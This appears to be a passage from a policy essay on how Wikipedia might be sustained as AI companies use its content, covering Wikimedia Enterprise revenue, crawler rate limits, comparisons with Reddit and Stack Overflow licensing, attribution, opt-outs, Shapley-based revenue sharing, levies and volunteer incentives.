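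Free accounts get 5,000 individual requests a month and new bulk copies twice a month, according to Wikimedia Enterprise's *Enhanced Free API Accounts*. That may be enough to train a model, but it is not enough for a search engine that has to answer questions about the same day's news.

In January 2026, on Wikipedia's 25th anniversary, the Foundation announced Amazon, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral AI and Perplexity as partners. *Wikimedia Foundation strikes deals with Amazon, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral AI, and Perplexity* notes that the Foundation did not disclose the financial terms. Google also pays, and smaller customers include the search engine Ecosia and the AI developer Pleias.

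The latest accounts from Wikimedia Enterprise run to June 2025, so they leave out any contracts signed after that.

| Year to June | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $3.4 million | $8.3 million |
| Expenses | $3.8 million | $4.4 million |
| Profit or loss after tax | −$0.4 million | $3.9 million |

The $8.3 million was 4.0% of the Foundation's revenue that year and is about 4% of its budget, which the New York Times article *Wikipedia is battling for the soul of the internet* (2026) puts at $208.6 million. Only the $3.9 million profit can pay for anything beyond the service itself, and that is less than 2% of the budget. The service had 13 customers on its paid tier, but some paid in kind or were still on trial.

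A Foundation policy caps this income at 30% of total revenue, or about $62 million at the 2025 level. Enterprise aims to grow by at least 10% a year. At exactly that rate, and if the Foundation's total revenue stayed the same, Enterprise would reach the cap in about 21 years. Another year of growth like 2025's would shorten that considerably.

The service does not bring in contributors by itself, because a company can pay for the data and still answer questions without sending anyone to Wikipedia. The Foundation says long contracts put it in a better position to ask for proper credit and have already reduced the burden of crawling.

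### How do limits on crawlers push companies to pay?

A company has little reason to pay for delivery if it can take as much as it likes for free. In March 2026 the Foundation began limiting how many requests a program can send to its public APIs. About 33% of API requests came from programs that did not identify themselves, according to the announcement copied in Wikimedia Phabricator's *Add support for new global API limits* (2026).

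MediaWiki's *Wikimedia APIs/Rate limits* gives the limits as of that spring.

| Who is asking | Requests allowed per hour |
|---|---|
| A program known only by its internet address | 500 |
| A program that has logged in | 10,000 |
| A bot that a Wikimedia community has approved | Very high |

English Wikipedia has about 7 million articles. At one article per request, an unidentified program would need 19 months to fetch them all, and a logged-in one would need 29 days. Many articles would change even within those 29 days. Companies that want a single old copy can still download one in bulk. The request limits therefore put the most pressure on companies that need fresh text, which also benefit most from continued checking.

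Crawlers can avoid the API limits by loading ordinary web pages. The Foundation restricts this too, but in July 2026 it could stop only about 30% of abusive requests, according to *Wikipedia is battling for the soul of the internet*. Some crawlers send their requests through home internet connections, and MediaWiki warns that measures against them can also affect real readers. Jimmy Wales told AFP that Wikipedia was starting to block misbehaving crawlers, "but we'll see how that goes" (quoted by Kitson).

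The API limits also affected some volunteers. The day after the first limits took effect, an editor who had been making more than 100,000 edits a month wrote that two tools for describing images on Wikimedia Commons had stopped working. Kinzler (2026), a software engineer at the Foundation, replied that such tools should work again if their users logged in or if the tools moved to the Foundation's servers. Kinzler wrote that the Foundation did not want to break them but "can't distinguish them from commercial scrapers". Users of OpenRefine, a program that cleans up data tables and matches them to Wikidata, had a similar problem. A forum thread, *Wikidata reconciliation service changes / Wikimedia rate limits*, describes how they redirected its matching service to the Foundation's servers, which are exempt from the limits.

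These repairs mostly need doing once, whereas uncontrolled crawling slows the site repeatedly. Crawlers also visit the bug tracker and code review site, according to the Wikimedia Foundation's *Bot traffic at Wikimedia*, so limiting them protects volunteers' work as well. The limits are probably worth keeping. The Foundation could reduce the damage by testing each new limit on the most heavily used volunteer tools first.

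### What do Reddit and Stack Overflow sell?

Reddit earns far more from its users' text. In the filing for its 2024 stock market listing, the company disclosed data licences worth $203 million over two to three years. At least $66.4 million of that was due in 2024, eight times what Enterprise earned in its best year. Reuters reported that Google alone would pay about $60 million a year.

Reddit and Enterprise sell different things, which probably explains much of the gap. Reddit's users give the company a broad licence to their posts, so it can charge others for permission to use them. Wikipedia's volunteers have already given everyone permission to reuse their work, so Enterprise can charge only for more convenient access.

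A licence may also bring in readers. Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan note that, after its agreement with Google, Reddit became one of the sources that AI Overviews cite most often. The timing does not prove that the agreement caused this, and Reddit's share of citations varies a lot between studies.

Stack Overflow announced deals with Google and OpenAI in 2024 but did not give the prices. Its users post under a Creative Commons licence much like Wikipedia's, so it is also largely selling convenient access. After the OpenAI announcement, some users tried to delete or overwrite their best answers in protest. The site restored the answers and suspended several of the accounts.

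Reddit's users had protested a year earlier when the company began charging for its API, which it did partly to stop AI developers from taking its data for free. In June 2023 moderators closed thousands of subreddits, most of them for a couple of days. The charges led several independent apps to shut down, and some moderators had used those apps for their unpaid work. Like the Wikimedia limits, the charges were aimed at heavy commercial users but made checking harder for volunteers.

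Neither company shares the licence money with the people who wrote the posts. Each could use the money to build better tools for moderators, but neither arrangement requires this. The protests show that some contributors strongly resented the deals, but not that the deals reduced contributions, since Stack Overflow was already shrinking quickly and most of the closed subreddits reopened.

### Can links bring readers and contributors back?

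The Foundation wants AI companies to name Wikipedia and link to it. According to MediaWiki, the Foundation is working on a common standard for credit that would cover content companies crawl, download or request through an API.

Links to sources have not been enough so far. AI Overviews already include them, but English Wikipedia still lost search visits. If Overviews caused the whole drop in clicks on ordinary search results in Pew's study, cited sources would need seven times as many clicks to make up for it.

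A more prominent link might do better. For example, an answer could name Wikipedia in the sentence that uses it and put the link there instead of in a row of small icons. Companies could easily test such designs on their own users, and publishing the results would make them more useful to Wikipedia.

Links also let readers check the answer. Xu and colleagues split AI Overviews into 98,020 claims and compared each with the pages the Overview cited. About 4% of the claims conflicted with those pages, and the text the researchers could retrieve did not address another 7%. Few readers follow the links, but those who do can catch some of these errors.

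An AI answer could also invite people to correct the article behind it. This would give readers of an Overview the edit button they lack, and it might bring in new editors, but it could easily overload the existing ones. If a chatbot with a billion users sent Wikipedia one error report a day for every 100,000 users, volunteers would receive 10,000 reports a day. At five minutes each, reading each day's reports would take more than 800 hours. A company would help more by first checking each report against a published source and discarding those the source doesn't support.

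According to Kitson, Wales has made a similar suggestion for news, that AI agents could alert editors to niche stories they would otherwise miss. Editors would still have to read the stories and write the text, so this would improve Wikipedia's coverage without saving them time.

### Would opting out of AI Overviews help?

News publishers want to keep their pages out of Google's AI answers without disappearing from its ordinary results. The Google-Extended setting keeps a site's content out of some of Google's AI products, but not AI Overviews. Publishers could keep text out of Overviews by blocking extracts, but this also removed the extracts from ordinary search results.

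The UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) gave Google "strategic market status" in search in October 2025, which allows it to set rules for the company. In January 2026, the CMA proposed letting publishers keep their content out of Google's AI Overviews. The European Commission opened a formal investigation in December 2025 into whether Google uses publishers' content in its AI answers without fair payment or a real chance to refuse. Such investigations have no legal deadline. In an October 2026 paper, Xu and colleagues name both authorities among those targeting Overviews.

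An opt-out would be worth less to Wikipedia than to a newspaper. Wikipedia carries no advertising, so losing a visit doesn't immediately reduce its income. Google could also write most Overviews without Wikipedia, since only about one in three contains a Wikipedia link. If Wikipedia opted out, readers would get answers based on other sites, and Wikipedia would lose the few clicks its links now bring. Other websites may legally copy its articles, so an Overview might cite an old copy instead.

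Even if an opt-out restored every visit that English Wikipedia lost to Overviews in 2024, edits would rise by only about 1.3%, assuming the returning visitors edited at the site's average rate.

Experience with news aggregators is another reason for caution about opting out. Google closed its news service in Spain in 2014, after a new law required it to pay publishers for extracts. Research cited by Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan found that Spanish publishers lost traffic as a result. The comparison is imperfect, because Google News mainly sent people to articles, while an AI Overview often answers the question itself. An opt-out that many publishers used together would have more effect, since Google could not replace them all so easily, and it could give them bargaining power. Opting out would be an odd choice for Wikipedia, whose volunteers want the information to reach as many people as possible.

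### How would Shapley-based revenue sharing work?

Revenue sharing would pay each source according to how much it contributed to an answer, which is difficult to work out because contributions overlap. In 1953 the mathematician Lloyd Shapley proposed a way to divide the proceeds of joint work. Participants join one at a time, and each one's share is the average amount they add across every possible order of joining.

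Suppose an AI system answers a question about a new law using a Wikipedia article and a newspaper report. The answer earns 8 cents with both sources, 6 cents with Wikipedia alone, 4 cents with the newspaper alone and nothing with neither.

| Order | Wikipedia adds | The newspaper adds |
|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia first | 6 | 2 |
| Newspaper first | 4 | 4 |
| Average | 5 | 3 |

Wikipedia therefore gets 5 cents and the newspaper gets 3, which adds up to the full 8 cents. Neither gets less just because the system read it second.

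Wikipedia could lose out under this scheme because so many sites copy it. If the newspaper were replaced by a site that had copied the Wikipedia article word for word, either source alone would earn 6 cents and the other would then add nothing, so each would get 3 cents. With nine such copies, Wikipedia would get only 0.6 cents, and anyone could claim a share by copying more articles. A fair scheme would have to trace each copy to the original and count the two as one source.

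The calculation also grows quickly with the number of sources. An Overview with eight sources has 256 possible combinations, and each needs its own version of the answer and an estimate of that version's value. A company could approximate the calculation for a sample of answers. For training data, the full calculation would require training a new model on every combination, so researchers look for shortcuts. Wang, Deng and colleagues proposed Shapley shares for copyright owners in *An Economic Solution to Copyright Challenges of Generative AI* (2024) and tested the method on image generators.

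A cruder formula would be enough for a first estimate. English Wikipedia supplied 4.4% of the links in the Overviews that Xu and colleagues collected. If a company divided $100 million a year among its sources according to their share of links, Wikipedia would get $4.4 million, slightly more than Enterprise's latest profit. ProRata.ai, an Enterprise customer, already promises to share the revenue from its AI answers with the publishers whose content they use.

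All of these formulas reward text that appears in answers, so they would work badly for paying individual editors. An editor who wrote a long article about a celebrity would earn something every day, while one who deleted a false claim from it would earn nothing for the deletion, even though Wikipedia needs that kind of work.

### Levies, public money and gifts

A levy would make every large company contribute, including those that now leave the cost to others. Many European countries already charge such a levy on devices that can copy music and films, and pass the money to rights holders. US search advertising brought in $102.9 billion in 2024, according to figures cited by Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan. A 0.1% levy on that revenue would raise about $103 million, half of the Foundation's annual budget. But newspapers, authors and film studios would want a share too. If Wikipedia again got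 4.4%, it would receive about $4.5 million.

Governments could also pay for maintenance directly. Since 2022, Germany's Sovereign Tech Fund has paid people to maintain open-source software that many companies use. Like software maintenance, checking an encyclopedia benefits everyone, but few people notice the work until it stops.

*Mining the commons*, an article in Internet Policy Review, warns against relying on donations and grants. Its example is OpenSSL, software that protects much of the internet's traffic and was once funded by roughly $2,000 a year in donations. The discovery of a serious flaw, Heartbleed, in 2014 brought in emergency money, but only in short bursts. The article calls for a lasting settlement among everyone with a stake in the commons.

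Public money would give politicians influence over an encyclopedia that writes about them. In 2025 a Trump administration official inquired into the Foundation's tax-exempt status, and a Republican-led congressional committee asked it to identify certain editors, according to *Wikipedia is battling for the soul of the internet*. A government that paid a third of the budget could make such requests much harder to refuse. Small grants from many countries, with fixed terms and no say over articles, would carry less risk.

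Companies can also contribute things other than money, as some Enterprise customers already do. Access to sources might help checking the most, since paywalls and blocked downloads stop both people and software from verifying citations. The Foundation's Wikipedia Library already gives experienced editors free access to many subscription databases. An AI company that negotiates a licence with a newspaper could ask the publisher to include Wikipedia's reviewers, at little extra cost.

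Free use of language models would help less, because the models are already cheap. About 78,000 visual-editor edits a month add citations to English Wikipedia. At a guess of 10 cents per check, checking them all would cost $7,800 a month. Obtaining the sources and handling false warnings are harder problems.

Engineers on loan could be more valuable. The Signpost (2026) reported in June that the Foundation had disbanded its Community Tech team, which built tools volunteers had asked for. Borrowed engineers could take over some of that work, but volunteers would need to choose the projects and be able to maintain the tools after the engineers left. Having company staff check articles would be riskier. Wikipedia requires people who edit as part of their jobs to disclose it, and an AI company's employees should avoid articles about their employer and its rivals.

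### Could payment put volunteers off?

People sometimes do less for a small payment than they would for nothing. Mellström and Johannesson (2008), in *Crowding Out in Blood Donation*, invited Swedish students to take the health check required of new blood donors. Among women, 52% took it without payment, 30% when offered about $7, and 53% when they could give the $7 to charity instead. Payment made no significant difference among men.

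Other evidence points the other way. *Economic Rewards to Motivate Blood Donations* (Lacetera, Macis and Slonim, 2013) reviewed 19 incentives that real donors had received, such as gift cards, and found that donations rose with 18 of them. Giving blood differs from settling disputes about sources over many years, so neither result transfers easily to Wikipedia.

Paying Wikipedia's editors for each edit would reward quantity. Some of the Open Knowledge Association's worst translations came from its fastest paid translators. Paying for each review could similarly reward reviewers who approve articles without opening the sources.

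The existing arrangements avoid most of this, since AI companies pay the Foundation and editors remain unpaid. Some editors may still feel they now work for Amazon or Meta. The reactions on Stack Overflow and Reddit make this plausible, but nobody has measured whether Enterprise has discouraged anyone from editing Wikipedia.

Recognition costs almost nothing, and the evidence for it is better. In *Fostering Public Good Contributions with Symbolic Awards*, Gallus (2017) describes an experiment on German-language Wikipedia in which randomly chosen newcomers received a purely symbolic award. The share still editing the following month was about 20% higher among recipients, and some of the effect lasted for a year.

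That is large compared with the losses AI may cause. If Wikipedia recruited 8% fewer newcomers but kept 20% more of them, it would end up with about 10% more (0.92 × 1.20 ≈ 1.10). The real gain would probably be smaller, because the 20% applies to the first month and an award that every newcomer received would soon mean less. The experiment also took place before chatbots, and it measured how many newcomers stayed, not how well they checked anything.

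### Would a few customers gain too much influence?

Enterprise brings in only 4% of the Foundation's revenue, so its customers have little power over the Foundation. Even if one company paid the entire $8.3 million and then left, the Foundation could cover the loss from its reserves. Customers would gain power as Enterprise grew. At the 30% cap, a customer that supplied half of Enterprise's income would pay about $31 million a year, and managers might hesitate to offend it.

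The Foundation has some protections. It reviews paying customers for risks to human rights, and its staff must tell the Board of Trustees in advance about unusually large or sensitive contracts. But customers may remain anonymous, so outsiders cannot see how much of the income comes from one company. The Foundation could publish the share its largest customer pays without naming that customer.

Google influences Wikipedia more through search traffic than through its payments. Search engines bring in 70–80% of Wikipedia's traffic, according to industry reports cited by Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan, and Google has about 90% of the world's search market. A change to Google's search page can therefore affect Wikipedia far more than the loss of a contract, and a cap on Enterprise's income doesn't reduce that influence. Wikipedia is still safer with several mid-sized customers and millions of small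 donors than with one large sponsor.

### Can money become review capacity?

The Foundation already has a lot of money. The Signpost reported record revenue for the year to June 2025. In December 2026, a UK donation appeal drew criticism because the Foundation had a reported $328 million in assets (International Business Times UK, *Wikipedia's UK Donation Plea Sparks Viral Backlash Over Its $328M Reserves*, 2026). That would cover about 19 months of spending if the Foundation could use all of it. The Foundation replied that servers, security and automated traffic cost more than before. The Institute for New Economic Thinking's *Wikipedia's Deep Ties to Big Tech* argues that donations are more than adequate.

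The Foundation's healthy finances have not guaranteed good relations with editors. *Editor strikes and Wikipedia might*, a newsletter issue from the consultancy Beutler Ink, describes the finances as "rosy" but also discusses a possible strike by editors. More than 1,000 editors had signed a pledge supporting staff the Foundation had dismissed. A strike by the most active editors could reduce volunteer checking within hours, and payments from AI companies would not replace those editors.

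An opinion article in The Signpost (2026) proposes raising grants to the community to 25% of the budget, or about $52 million a year. Grants can pay for training, travel, books and meetings, but they would add review capacity only if they went to people who check articles or teach others to check them. A grant for an event that produces hundreds of new articles could instead use up reviewers' time.

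Wiki Education is the best example of using money to increase review capacity. Its paid staff train students and follow up on suspicious edits, so volunteers have less to check. It also brings in many new editors, though a lot of them presumably stop when their course ends.

Enterprise's $3.9 million profit could pay for more of this. If a full-time reviewer cost $80,000 a year, it would cover about 48 of them. If each spent 1,600 hours a year on reviews that took one hour, they could check 77,000 articles, about eight times the 9,000 or so that users of the translation tool WikiVault create on Korean Wikipedia each year. The salary and review time are guesses, and an article with hundreds of references would take much longer.

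The Foundation should probably not employ the paid reviewers itself. It avoids making decisions about content, partly to keep volunteers in charge, and a paid department that approved articles would change that. Volunteers might also leave the dull work to the paid reviewers and gradually lose the habit of doing it, much as the upstream farmers in Nepal stopped needing their neighbours once they had concrete dams. Independent groups such as Wiki Education and the national Wikimedia associations could instead use the money to help newcomers check their own work, while volunteers kept the final say over every article.
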